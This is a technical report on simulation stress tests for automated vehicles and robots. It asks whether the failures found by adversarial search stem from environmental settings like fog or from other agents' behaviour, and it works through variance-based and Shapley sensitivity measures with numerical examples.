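# Parametric and behavioural stress tests: do the safety failures an adversary finds depend on a few environmental settings?

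## What a stress test varies, and why the cause of a failure matters

Engineers stress-test automated cars, robots and ships, mostly in simulation, to find the situations in which they do something dangerous before anyone is at risk. A search program sets up a run, scores how close it came to an accident, then changes the set-up and tries again until it has found accidents for the engineers to examine. The set-up can include fog, rain, light and the grip of the road, as well as where other people and vehicles start, how fast they go and what they do from one moment to the next. The engineers then have to work out what caused each accident, because the search returns a whole run with all its settings and doesn't identify which ones mattered.

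Two collisions at the same simulated crossing show why the cause of a failure matters. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) simulates a two-lane road with no traffic, a car with a target speed of 25 miles per hour, and a pedestrian near the kerb. The test had no weather, so the first collision is hypothetical. In it, the car relies on a camera and the search program has turned the fog up to its maximum, so the camera cannot detect a person more than eight metres away. At 25 miles per hour, braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs a little over ten metres to stop, so it hits a person standing still in the lane. In the second collision, the air is clear and the camera works perfectly, but the pedestrian steps off the kerb just as the car arrives. The paper's search found collisions of this second kind because its driving program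 ignored anyone who had not yet entered the road.

If poor visibility causes a collision, an engineer will consider adding a radar, or a rule that slows the car in poor visibility and keeps it parked in the worst. These changes don't help when the cause is a dangerous move by another road user. In one of their three set-ups, Koren and colleagues blame the car and suggest that it should sense pedestrians beyond the kerb. In the other two, they blame a pedestrian who moved towards the car, and they concede that such collisions give the designer no idea what to improve. The two causes also tend to affect different parts of the driving system. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that perception errors sometimes make no decisive difference to planning and control, whereas dangerous moves by other traffic often affect them directly.

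The safety claims differ too. If fog alone explains the collision, the developer can claim that the car is safe below a certain fog density, and an instrument can check whether that condition holds during a drive. Even this claim assumes that there are no unexpected failures at densities between those tested. No instrument can establish in advance that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, so a claim about the second collision has to rest on how pedestrians move and how often they move unsafely. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a systematic review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) hold that an automated car should survive a certain amount of misbehaviour by others. They acknowledge that the line between such misbehaviour and misbehaviour outside the car's operational design domain (the conditions in which its makers declare it fit to operate) may be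 vague. They also count heavy fog as critical for most camera-based detection, so a collision in heavy fog may reveal little about this particular car.

### System, adversary, failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a stress test using a few symbols. The *system under test* is the driving program or other controller whose safety is in doubt. An *adversary* applies a sequence of disturbances *x* to the system's environment, and the simulator computes the resulting sequence of states, *s* = *f*(*x*). A safety property ψ defines which sequences of states are acceptable. At the crossing, ψ might be that the car and pedestrian never touch. A *failure* is a run in which *f*(*x*) violates ψ. The adversary is a search program, also called a test generator, and need not represent a real attacker.

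This sense of "failure" is wider than the one Zhang and colleagues take from the car industry's standard ISO 26262, where a failure follows from a fault. Nothing is broken in either collision at the crossing. The camera in the fog and the driving program at the kerb both work as built, but not well enough to prevent a collision.

Any claim about what failures depend on also depends on how the tester defines a failure. Koren and colleagues counted every collision, so their failures included some they could not blame on the car. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, hold the tested car at fault only when its front edge hits something while the car is moving faster than half a metre per second. The same collision could be a failure under the first rule and a pass under the second.

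### From a range of values to a single run

A search can only find failures it can reach by changing the settings it is allowed to vary. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the steps from an idea to a test. A *functional scenario* describes a situation in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". A *logical scenario* replaces the words with a list of parameters and a range of values for each, V₁ to Vₙ, so the possible tests fill the space V₁ × … × Vₙ. A *concrete scenario* is one point in that space, with a single value for every parameter. It becomes a test case when a rule for passing and failing is added.

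Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019) give a short example program of this kind in *Paracosm*, a framework for writing driving tests. The program varies light intensity from 0.2 to 1.0, allows two, four or six lanes, and sets fog to zero. A search over that logical scenario can find a collision in poor light on a six-lane road, but it can't find one in fog, however badly the car copes with fog. The parking test in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) deliberately leaves out weather, on the ground that it is not essential in a confined car park. That may well be right, but the test cannot confirm it. More generally, Neurohr and colleagues write that a search for critical scenarios captures only those dangers that the listed parameters influence and that the simulator computes accurately.

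This matters for any comparison between weather and behaviour, because researchers have varied the two very unequally. In Zhang and colleagues' count, 81 studies vary moving objects such as vehicles and pedestrians, and 30 vary weather and similar conditions. Among studies that test planning and control alone, the figures are 37 and 2. It makes sense that so few of these vary weather, because a planner tested alone receives the positions of other road users directly, perhaps with some noise added, and does not rely on a camera that fog could obscure. The 37 studies therefore do not show that fog is harmless.

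Zhang and colleagues then divide the parameters of a logical scenario by whether and when they change. Some have the same value in every test, like the fog in the example program. Others vary from test to test but stay constant within a run. The rest change during the run, and they call the series of values a *parameter trajectory*. Constant fog is one number, whereas Koren and colleagues' adversary sets six numbers per pedestrian at every time step (two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements), or 600 per pedestrian over a run of 100 steps. An adversary that sets 600 numbers may well find more failures than an adversary that sets one, but this would not by itself show that pedestrians are more dangerous than fog.

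### Two distinctions, four kinds of input

The fog collision and the badly timed step differ in two ways. The fog was part of the surroundings and stayed constant throughout the run. The step was another agent's action, and the adversary chose it during the run. One difference can occur without the other, as in the crossing examples below, though the two are easy to confuse.

| | Fixed before the run | Changing during the run |
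|---|---|---|
| **Environment** | Fog density stays at 80 per cent throughout | Fog thickens as the car approaches |
| **Other agents** | The pedestrian sets off after three seconds at a preset speed | The adversary picks the pedestrian's next move at every step |

Some tests fix the environment in advance, such as a Paracosm test in which the generator picks a fog density or light level and keeps it for the whole run. Weather that changes during a run is rarer. *DeepQTest* (2023) uses a learning program that reconfigures the car's operating environment step by step, with weather drawn from real-world data. *Self-Adaptive Driving in Nonstationary Environments through Conjectural Online Lookahead Adaptation* (2022) gives a clearer example, though it involves no adversary. It varies cloud, rain and puddles as a function of time, in runs of up to a minute in the driving simulator CARLA.

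Wu and colleagues give an example in which the other agents are fixed in advance. They freeze the programs that drive all the vehicles and search only over where an added vehicle starts and where it is heading. They point out that most earlier methods take the opening scene from recorded traffic and then search over behaviour. In the Waymo recordings they use, the recording car never moves in about 20 per cent of the logs, and about 30 per cent of opening frames have no other road user within ten metres, so an adversary that can change only behaviour has little scope to cause a failure. The parking test mentioned above belongs in the same cell. A parked car hides a pedestrian, and the search sets the speed of the tested car, the speed of the pedestrian and the delay before the pedestrian starts to run, so even the timing of the pedestrian's movement is a single number chosen in advance.

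In the last cell, Koren and colleagues' adversary steers the pedestrian throughout the run. It also sets the errors in the car's measurements, so strictly it belongs in the environment row as well. Their results show why the cause of a failure shouldn't be inferred from the kind of test that found it. Two of their set-ups had one pedestrian each and differed in a single preset number, the pedestrian's starting point, which was two metres further from the road in the second. The search penalised every departure from an average walk. The best collision it found had a penalty of 62 in the first set-up and 1.7 in the second, where a pedestrian who more or less kept walking would meet the car anyway. The second collision is also the one for which Koren and colleagues blame the car. Although the adversary could choose the pedestrian's every step, most of what caused that collision was set before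 the run began.

### The words for it

Researchers have not settled on a pair of names for the environmental settings and the behaviour that a stress test can vary. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, split a scenario into a static environment, the initial conditions of moving objects, and the sequential behaviour of those objects. They count traffic lights as static, although the lights change. Majumdar and colleagues also call the environment static and the actors dynamic, but they let road friction vary over time with the weather. In *Bridging Simulation and Usability* (2025), the "dynamic parameters" are speeds and lane offsets that a user enters beforehand. The word "environment" is ambiguous too, and *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) gives the speed of the vehicle in front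 as an example of dynamically changing the environment.

"Behavioural" is the most confusing term, because it can describe either the tested vehicle or the adversary. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) lists 21 behavioural competencies that the tested vehicle must have, and combines them with weather, lighting and road friction. In this report, the word describes the adversary's moves. In a *behavioural stress test*, the adversary chooses what other agents do, step by step, during the run. In a *parametric stress test*, it sets scenario parameters before the run and doesn't change them afterwards, whether they describe fog or a pedestrian's walking speed. Wu and colleagues' test is therefore parametric, even though the simulated traffic moves and reacts. A test in which the adversary changes the weather during the run is neither parametric nor behavioural.

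### Sufficient, necessary, frequent

Suppose a search finds a collision with the fog at its maximum. Corso and colleagues call this *falsification*, which means finding one sequence of disturbances that violates the safety property. The collision proves that the system can fail, but not that the fog contributed, since the same run might have ended in a collision in clear weather. Attributing the failure to the fog requires answering three questions.

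Maximum fog is sufficient for failure if the system fails in it almost whatever else happens, so that P(failure | fog) is close to 1. The situation still has to be specified, since maximum fog over an empty crossing injures nobody. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a *triggering condition*, such as glare, which sets off the wrong behaviour in the system, from a *safety-critical operational situation*, such as a short gap to the vehicle in front, without which that behaviour does no harm. Sufficiency is always relative to a situation of the second kind. The same question applies to behaviour. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) searches for short logical descriptions of disturbances that lead to failure. For one version of a crosswalk, it finds a pedestrian acceleration that brings the person into the road just as the car passes.

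If fog is necessary for the failures, they should almost disappear when it clears, so P(failure | no fog) is close to 0. A setting can be sufficient without being necessary, and vice versa. Maximum fog may guarantee a collision with anyone in the lane, while badly timed steps still cause other collisions in clear air. Or moderate fog and a slightly early step may each be harmless alone but produce a collision together, so both are necessary for that collision and neither is sufficient. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar evening crossing, where the danger depends on a combination of the car's speed, the visibility and the distance to the pedestrian. Sensitivity indices replace these all-or-nothing tests with a measure of degree, the share of the variation in an outcome that each input explains.

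The remaining question is how often the setting occurs in use. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes this precise with a *nominal distribution*, the spread of runs that one expects in operation. For fog, the overall failure rate is

P(failure) = P(failure | fog) × P(fog) + P(failure | no fog) × P(no fog).

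Suppose a car fails in 90 per cent of encounters in dense fog and in 0.1 per cent of the others. If one encounter in a hundred happens in dense fog, fog accounts for about 90 per cent of the failures. If the same car meets dense fog in only one encounter in ten thousand, fog accounts for about 8 per cent, and the engineers should work on other causes of failure, such as pedestrians. If a tester instead draws fog density evenly from its whole range and counts the top tenth as dense, fog's share rises to 99 per cent. Of the 45 studies in Zhang and colleagues' review that searched over parameters held constant during a run, nine used realistic distributions. The review treats the rest as having drawn their values evenly.

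## How to measure a parameter's influence on failure

Four imaginary cars illustrate the cases a measure of influence must distinguish. Each car meets the pedestrian at the crossing, and two inputs describe the run: the fog density *f* (unrelated to the simulator's function *f*) and the delay *u* before the pedestrian steps out. The inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

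- System A fails when *f* exceeds 0.9.
- System B fails when *f* exceeds 0.8 and *u* exceeds 0.5.
- System C fails when *u* exceeds 0.9.
- System D fails when either *f* or *u* exceeds 0.95.

A, B and C each fail in 10 per cent of runs and D fails in 9.75 per cent, so an engineer could hardly tell them apart from their failure rates alone. But a sensor unaffected by fog would eliminate the failures of A and B, roughly halve those of D, and have no effect on those of C.

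### Changing one setting at a time

The obvious way to measure an input's influence is to change it and leave the rest alone. The tester starts from an ordinary run, moves the fog to its lowest and highest values, notes what happens, puts the fog back, and then does the same with the delay. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain that this method is appealing because if only the fog changed, any change in the outcome must come from the fog. It also takes few runs. Le Maitre and Prorok (2020), in *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic*, put the minimum at *d* + 1 for *d* inputs.

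Suppose a tester starts from an ordinary run, with fog at 0.1 and delay at 0.3, and changes one input at a time. In system A, raising the fog to 1 causes a collision and changing the delay does not, so the tester correctly concludes that only the fog matters. In system B, raising the fog to 1 has no effect because the pedestrian still steps out early, and raising the delay to 1 has no effect because the air is still clear. The tester would conclude that neither input matters, even though the system fails one time in ten. If the starting delay were 0.6, raising the fog would cause a collision but raising the delay would not, and the tester would wrongly conclude that only the fog matters. In both cases the tester has missed an *interaction*, where changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of the two separate changes.

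More inputs make the problem worse. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible settings of three inputs as a cube, with the ordinary run at its centre. Moving one input at a time from there reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, and every point the tester can reach lies inside a sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, it fills a quarter of one per cent of the corresponding space, so more than 99.75 per cent goes unexplored, including all the corners, where several settings are extreme at once. (Even this is generous, because the tester explores only a cross inside the sphere.)

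One-at-a-time variation is adequate if the model is linear, because each input then has the same effect whatever the values of the others. A pass-or-fail outcome is not linear because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and could establish that the model was linear in fewer than one in ten, yet about a third relied on one-at-a-time methods for their sensitivity analysis. The method can also overstate an input's influence. In Le Maitre and Prorok's traffic simulations, it indicated three weak influences that a fuller analysis, with 36,000 sampled points, did not confirm.

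### Splitting the variance

A fuller analysis changes all the inputs at once. The tester draws many runs at random from the input distribution, then works out how much of the variation in the outcome each input accounts for.

Let *Z* be 1 if a run ends in failure and 0 if it does not. If *p* is the failure rate, *Z* has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is zero when the system always or never fails and largest when *p* = 1/2, so it measures how uncertain the outcome is before the run.

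Now suppose the tester learns the fog density and nothing else. The estimated chance of failure moves from *p* to E[*Z* | *f*], the failure rate at that density. If fog matters a great deal, this conditional rate swings widely from one density to another, and if fog doesn't matter, it stays at *p*. The variance splits exactly into two parts:

Var(*Z*) = Var(E[*Z* | *f*]) + E[Var(*Z* | *f*)].

The first part is the variation that fog density explains. The second is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the density is known. Dividing the first part by the whole gives the *first-order index*, which for any input *X*ᵢ is

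*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Z* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Z*).

The *total index* comes from asking the opposite question. Suppose the tester learns every input except *X*ᵢ, written *X*₋ᵢ. Whatever uncertainty is left must come from *X*ᵢ, either by itself or in combination with the others:

*T*ᵢ = 1 − Var(E[*Z* | *X*₋ᵢ]) / Var(*Z*).

The gap between the two indices measures interaction. To see why, write the outcome as a sum of parts:

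*Z* = *p* + *g*_f(*f*) + *g*_u(*u*) + *g*_fu(*f*, *u*).

Here *g*_f is E[*Z* | *f*] − *p*, the amount by which knowing the fog shifts the failure rate, and *g*_u is the same for the delay. The last part, *g*_fu, is whatever the first three leave over. Each of the *g* parts averages to zero over any one of its inputs, and because fog and delay are independent, the product of two different parts also averages to zero. Their variances therefore add up:

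Var(*Z*) = *V*_f + *V*_u + *V*_fu.

The first-order index for fog is *V*_f divided by Var(*Z*), and the total index is (*V*_f + *V*_fu) divided by Var(*Z*). With *d* inputs, Var(*Z*) is the sum of up to 2ᵈ − 1 terms, one for each input, pair, triple and so on, so analysts usually report only the first-order and total indices.

These are the *Sobol' indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (Raguet and Marrel, 2018) notes that two other pairs of researchers proposed the same ratio in 1990.

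### System B, step by step

System B fails with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so Var(*Z*) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

For fog, the conditional failure rate is 0.5 when *f* exceeds 0.8, which happens in a fifth of runs, and zero otherwise. The variance of that rate is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

*V*_f = 0.2 × 0.5² − 0.1² = 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

For the delay, the conditional failure rate is 0.2 when *u* exceeds 0.5, which happens in half the runs, and zero otherwise:

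*V*_u = 0.5 × 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01.

The first-order indices are 0.04 / 0.09 = 0.44 for fog and 0.01 / 0.09 = 0.11 for the delay. The total index for fog is the share of variance that remains once the delay is known, 1 − 0.11 = 0.89, and for the delay it is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.04 of variance, or 44 per cent of the total. The last three columns show the parts of *Z* that produce this variance, and in each row they add up to *Z* when combined with the mean of 0.1.

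| Run | Probability | *Z* | Fog part | Delay part | Interaction part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog, late step | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Dense fog, early step | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Thinner fog, late step | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Thinner fog, early step | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Adding the separate effects of fog and delay predicts too few failures when both are bad and too many when only the fog is bad. The interaction term corrects both errors.

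The same steps give the indices for the other three systems.

| System | Failure rate | First-order, fog | First-order, delay | Total, fog | Total, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 10% | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 9.75% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Reliability engineers would call B a parallel system, which fails only if all its failure conditions hold, and D a series system, which fails if any one of them does. Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*, derive first-order and total indices for both kinds of system and use them differently. An input with a high first-order index is worth measuring, because learning its value would change the estimated failure rate the most. A tester can safely hold an input fixed if its total index is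 near zero, but a low first-order index isn't enough. In B, the delay has a first-order index of only 0.11, but fixing it at 0.3 would remove every failure.

The first-order index also brings together the questions of sufficiency and necessity. In these four systems, only crossing a threshold matters. If *q* is the probability of fog beyond the threshold, *a* the failure rate in that fog and *b* the failure rate otherwise, then

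*S*_f = *q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

The index reaches 1 only if dense fog is both sufficient (*a* = 1) and necessary (*b* = 0) for failure, as in A. Dense fog is necessary but not sufficient in B (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0), and sufficient but not necessary in D (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.05). The first-order indices for fog are similar in B and D, at 0.44 and 0.49, but the total indices are 0.89 and 0.51. Anyone who calls a parameter dominant therefore needs to say which index they used. In B, fog alone explains 44% of the variance, while fog and its interactions with other parameters together explain 89%.

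### Influence on failure and influence on performance

Many sensitivity studies analyse a continuous score, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian, rather than the failure itself. The two analyses can give quite different results. Suppose that system A passes the pedestrian with a gap of 10 − 9*u* metres, where *u* is the delay, whenever the fog is at or below 0.9, and hits the pedestrian (a gap of zero) whenever the fog is denser. The delay explains 62 per cent of the variance in the gap and fog only 31 per cent. But the delay has no influence on whether the car hits anyone, because it changes the gap only in thinner fog, where the gap is always safe.

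Raguet and Marrel call the analysis of failure *target sensitivity analysis*. It replaces the score, as above, with a variable that is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2018) applies it to a standard test function with three inputs. A run counts as a failure if the function falls below zero, which happens about six times in a thousand. For the function's value, a direct calculation gives the second input the largest first-order index, 0.44, and the third input an index of zero. For failure, all three first-order indices are below 0.07, and the third input has the highest total index, 0.93. A tester who ranked the inputs by their first-order effect on the function's value would therefore put the third input last, even though it is the most involved in failure.

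Replacing a score with a pass-or-fail outcome can also create interactions. In another of Lemaître and colleagues' examples, the system fails when a weighted sum of four independent inputs exceeds a threshold. The inputs do not interact in the sum, and the most heavily weighted one explains 68 per cent of its variance. The failure rate is about 1.4 per cent, and for failure the same input has a first-order index of 0.26 and a total index of 0.94. This is because a sum rarely passes a high threshold unless several inputs push in the same direction at once. Papaioannou and Straub report the general pattern: as failures of this kind become rarer, first-order indices fall and total indices rise. So when failures are rare, a low first-order index is weak evidence that a parameter doesn't matter. (The pattern isn't universal. Raising both thresholds in system D moves its first-order indices towards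 0.5, not towards zero.)

*Conditional sensitivity analysis* uses only the failure region and measures how much each parameter explains the differences between failures. Suppose that in A's collisions, the speed of impact depends only on how late the pedestrian steps out. A target analysis gives fog an index of 1 and the delay 0, while a conditional analysis of impact speed gives fog 0 and the delay 1. Both are correct, but the first concerns how to prevent collisions and the second how to make them less severe. Raguet and Marrel warn that the two can differ widely. They would be easy to confuse when an adversary provides only a set of failures.

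Selecting only the failures also makes previously independent inputs dependent. In system D, any failing run with thin fog must have a delay above 0.95, so among the failures, knowing the fog density helps predict the delay. The sum of variances above assumes independent inputs, so it doesn't hold among the failures.

### When dense fog is rare

So far, every fog density has been equally likely, which is convenient but not realistic. Suppose now that fog above 0.8 occurs in 2 per cent of runs instead of 20 per cent, and that system B itself does not change. The failure rate falls to 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and the variance to 0.0099. The two parts become

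*V*_f = 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01² = 0.0049 and *V*_u = 0.5 × 0.02² − 0.01² = 0.0001.

The first-order indices are now 0.49 for fog and 0.01 for the delay, and the total indices are 0.99 and 0.51. Making dense fog rarer has made fog more dominant because every failure still needs dense fog, which few runs now have, whereas half of all runs have a late step.

Where dense fog is normal, the ranking reverses. If dense fog occurs in 90 per cent of runs, the delay has a total index of 0.91 and fog only 0.18. System D differs in that fog has almost no influence when it rarely exceeds its threshold, because late steps still cause failures without it.

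| System | Runs with fog above the threshold | Failure rate | First-order, fog | First-order, delay | Total, fog | Total, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20% | 10% | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| B | 2% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| B | 90% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| D | 5% | 9.75% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Dominance therefore depends on both the system and the input distribution. The claim that "fog dominates this car's failures" is incomplete without the distributions of fog and everything else that varied. The indices also measure shares of influence rather than amounts, which is why fog can be more dominant in the second row of the table than in the first, even though the car fails a tenth as often.

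Lemaître and colleagues estimate the failure rate under a changed distribution by reweighting the runs they already have, so a tester who doubts the original distribution doesn't have to run everything again. To move B from 20 to 2 per cent dense fog, each run in dense fog counts as 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1 of a run, and each of the others as 0.98 / 0.8 = 1.225. They use this method to define a different measure of influence, the relative change in the failure rate when one input's distribution shifts. It suits an engineer who isn't sure how foggy the car's routes will be and wants to know how much that uncertainty affects the failure rate.

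### Rain and slippery roads

The Sobol' indices also assume that the inputs are independent, but weather inputs are not. Suppose it rains in a fifth of runs. The road is slippery in half of the rainy runs and never in the dry ones, and the car fails exactly when the road is slippery. Road friction then has a first-order index of 1. Rain has an index of 0.44, by the same calculation as for fog in system B, since the car fails in half of the rainy runs and in none of the others. The two indices add up to 1.44, so they cannot be shares of one whole. Using the total indices does not solve the problem. Rain's total index is zero, because rain adds nothing once the friction is known, and friction's is 0.56, which is less than its first-order index.

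Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, propose a way out that borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the explained variance. For a group of inputs *A*, the *closed index* is the share of variance that the group explains when all of its values are known:

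*S*(*A*) = Var(E[*Z* | *X*_A]) / Var(*Z*).

Let the inputs join one at a time, and credit each with the rise in the closed index when it joins. If rain joins first, it gets 0.44 and friction gets the remaining 0.56. If friction joins first, it gets 1 and rain gets nothing. The *Shapley effect* is the average over all possible orders, in this case 0.22 for rain and 0.78 for friction. For *d* inputs, the formula is

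Shᵢ = (1/*d*) Σ_A [*S*(*A* ∪ {*i*}) − *S*(*A*)] / C(*d* − 1, |*A*|),

where the sum runs over every group *A* that leaves out input *i*, |*A*| is the size of the group, and C(*d* − 1, |*A*|) is the number of groups of that size. The results are never negative and always sum to one, whether or not the inputs are correlated.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) notes that Shapley effects cannot separate interaction from dependence, and that they can give a positive value to an input that has no effect on the outcome. System B illustrates the first limitation. Its fog and delay are independent, and their Shapley effects are 0.67 and 0.33 because each input receives half of the interaction. In the rain example, the inputs do not interact, and the formula divides their overlap instead. Someone who sees only the Shapley effects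 can't tell whether the formula divided an interaction or an overlap.

The second limitation matters when deciding how to prevent failures. In the example, a camera that works better in rain would prevent none of the failures, while a rule against driving in rain would prevent all of them, so an effect of 0.22 is a poor guide to either choice. An alternative is to treat rain and friction as a single input, "wet road", but Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that the analysis then gives no figure for the individual inputs.

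### How many runs it takes

A direct estimate of Var(E[*Z* | *f*]) would fix the fog at one density, run the simulator many times, move to the next density and start again. The usual shortcut, known as *pick-freeze*, needs only pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair share the same fog density, and everything else is drawn afresh for the second. If fog influences failure, the two runs will tend to fail together, and

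Var(E[*Z* | *f*]) = P(both runs fail) − *p*².

In system B, two runs with the same fog both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Two unrelated runs would both fail with probability 0.01, and the difference is the 0.04 found earlier. Raguet and Marrel note as drawbacks that the tester has to choose the runs specially and that the number of runs grows with the number of inputs.

The standard design needs *n*(*d* + 2) runs. Two independent samples take *n* runs each, and each of the *d* inputs takes another *n*, in which that input's values come from one sample and all the rest from the other. *Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026), a design exercise for a pair of satellites, had 18 uncertain inputs and used *n* = 1000, which came to 20,000 runs. A driving simulator that took a minute per run would need about two weeks to do that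 many on one machine. Computing Shapley effects can take far more runs, since 18 inputs form 262,144 groups. Monteiro and colleagues avoid most of these groups by averaging over a random selection of the orders in which inputs can join a group.

Rare failures are the bigger difficulty. Monteiro and colleagues give a rule of thumb that estimating the failure rate alone, with an error of 10 per cent, takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs when the rate is about 10⁻ʳ. That is enough runs to produce roughly 100 failures, so a failure rate of one in ten requires 1000 runs and a rate of one in ten thousand requires a million. In *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025), a study of power grids, direct sampling produced an average of 1.6 failures in 3700 runs, too few for any sensitivity analysis.

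Estimating the indices takes more runs than estimating the failure rate, because pick-freeze depends on pairs of runs that both fail. Suppose system B meets dense fog in 2 per cent of runs, and the tester can run 10,000 pairs for each input. By chance alone, both runs would fail in about one pair. Among pairs that share their fog, about 50 should fail together, so the large influence of fog is clear. Among pairs that share their delay, the expected number is two, which the tester cannot reliably distinguish from one, so the estimate for the delay is nearly all noise.

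Lemaître and colleagues' results show the same thing at a larger scale. They repeated the analysis of the weighted-sum system 50 times, with 600,000 runs each time. Estimates of a first-order index of 0.26 varied by about 5 per cent between repetitions, while the typical variation for an index of 0.0017 was one and a half times the index itself. In another case, some of their estimates of small indices were negative, which is impossible for the true value. A very small published index therefore needs an error bar before anyone treats it as evidence of no influence.

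*Importance sampling* reduces the problem by drawing more runs from the conditions where failures are likely, then weighting each run to correct for the oversampling. *Shapley Effect Estimation in Reliability-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis with Correlated Inputs* (Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio, 2022) uses it to estimate Shapley effects when failures are rare, and its method can reuse the runs already made to estimate the failure rate. Other methods, including that of Monteiro and colleagues, use only the failing runs, the failure rate and the input distribution.

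### A whole walk as one input

Koren and colleagues' adversary sets 600 numbers for a pedestrian. Comparing fog with each of these numbers separately would understate the pedestrian's influence. Suppose the pedestrian takes 100 small, independent steps, each towards the road or away from it, and enters the road if enough of them go towards it. If every step counts equally, the 100 first-order indices are equal and cannot sum to more than one, so none can exceed 0.01, even though the steps together fully determine whether the pedestrian enters the road.

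The remedy is to treat the whole sequence as one grouped input, which the closed index already allows. Papaioannou and Straub recommend this index when a set of variables represents one physical quantity, and they give the example of a material whose properties vary from place to place. For the walk, the first-order index of the group is

*S*_walk = Var(E[*Z* | all 100 steps]) / Var(*Z*),

which includes any interactions among the steps. The total index of the group adds the interactions between the walk and everything outside it, such as fog.

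If all the inputs are divided into two groups, environment and behaviour, the variance of failure splits into three shares that sum to one: environment alone, behaviour alone, and the interaction between them. Comparing a parametric stress test with a behavioural one would require these shares. Grouping also reduces the number of runs. With the standard design, treating fog and 600 other numbers as separate inputs would take 603*n* runs, while two groups take 4*n*.

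The tester still has to decide what goes in each group. Putting all 600 of the adversary's numbers under "behaviour" would count errors in the car's measurements as misbehaviour by the pedestrian.

The two groups must also be independent, which is hard to satisfy when agents react to their surroundings. A pedestrian who hurries in the rain, or who stops on seeing the car brake, takes a path that depends partly on the weather. One solution is to use the random draws that decide how the pedestrian reacts as input, instead of the resulting path. Another is to use Shapley effects, with environment and behaviour as the two players, and accept that the overlap is split evenly between them.

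Finally, a sequence of actions needs an input distribution, just as fog does, and a search does not supply one. An adversary that has learned to make pedestrians step out at the worst moment mostly produces runs in which they step out late. If 90 per cent of its runs in system B had a delay above 0.5, while fog values stayed evenly spread, the delay's total index would fall from 0.56 to 0.12 and fog's would rise from 0.89 to 0.98, although neither the car nor the real pedestrians had changed.

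## How to tell what an adversary's failures depend on

The indices above describe runs drawn from an input distribution. A tester who has used an adversary often has only a list of failures, and the obvious way to analyse it is to count how many happened under each setting. If 90 per cent of the failures happened in dense fog, fog looks like the cause.

The count can mislead even when fog has no effect. System C fails only when the pedestrian steps out late. Suppose the adversary begins every search in dense fog, changes one setting at a time, and keeps a change only if it brings the car closer to a collision. Changing the fog never does, so every failure on the list happens in dense fog.

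A quick check is to compare the failures with the passing runs. In this example, both have the same dense fog, so there is no reason to blame the fog. Raguet and Marrel trace this kind of comparison to Spear and Hornberger (1980), who measured the largest gap between an input's cumulative distribution among the failures and among the other runs. The method has trouble with rare failures and with interactions between inputs. If a car failed whenever fog and delay were both in the upper half of their ranges or both in the lower half, fog would look the same among failures and passes, even though moving it from one half to the other would change the outcome of every run.

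### What a search tends to return

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. Only the third requires finding different failures in the proportions in which they would really occur. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) reports that methods built for the first task tend to find one kind of failure repeatedly. Searching for the most likely failure does not necessarily solve this problem. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020) notes that adaptive stress testing, the method Koren and colleagues used, can make the failures it finds more probable without exploring the range of possible failures.

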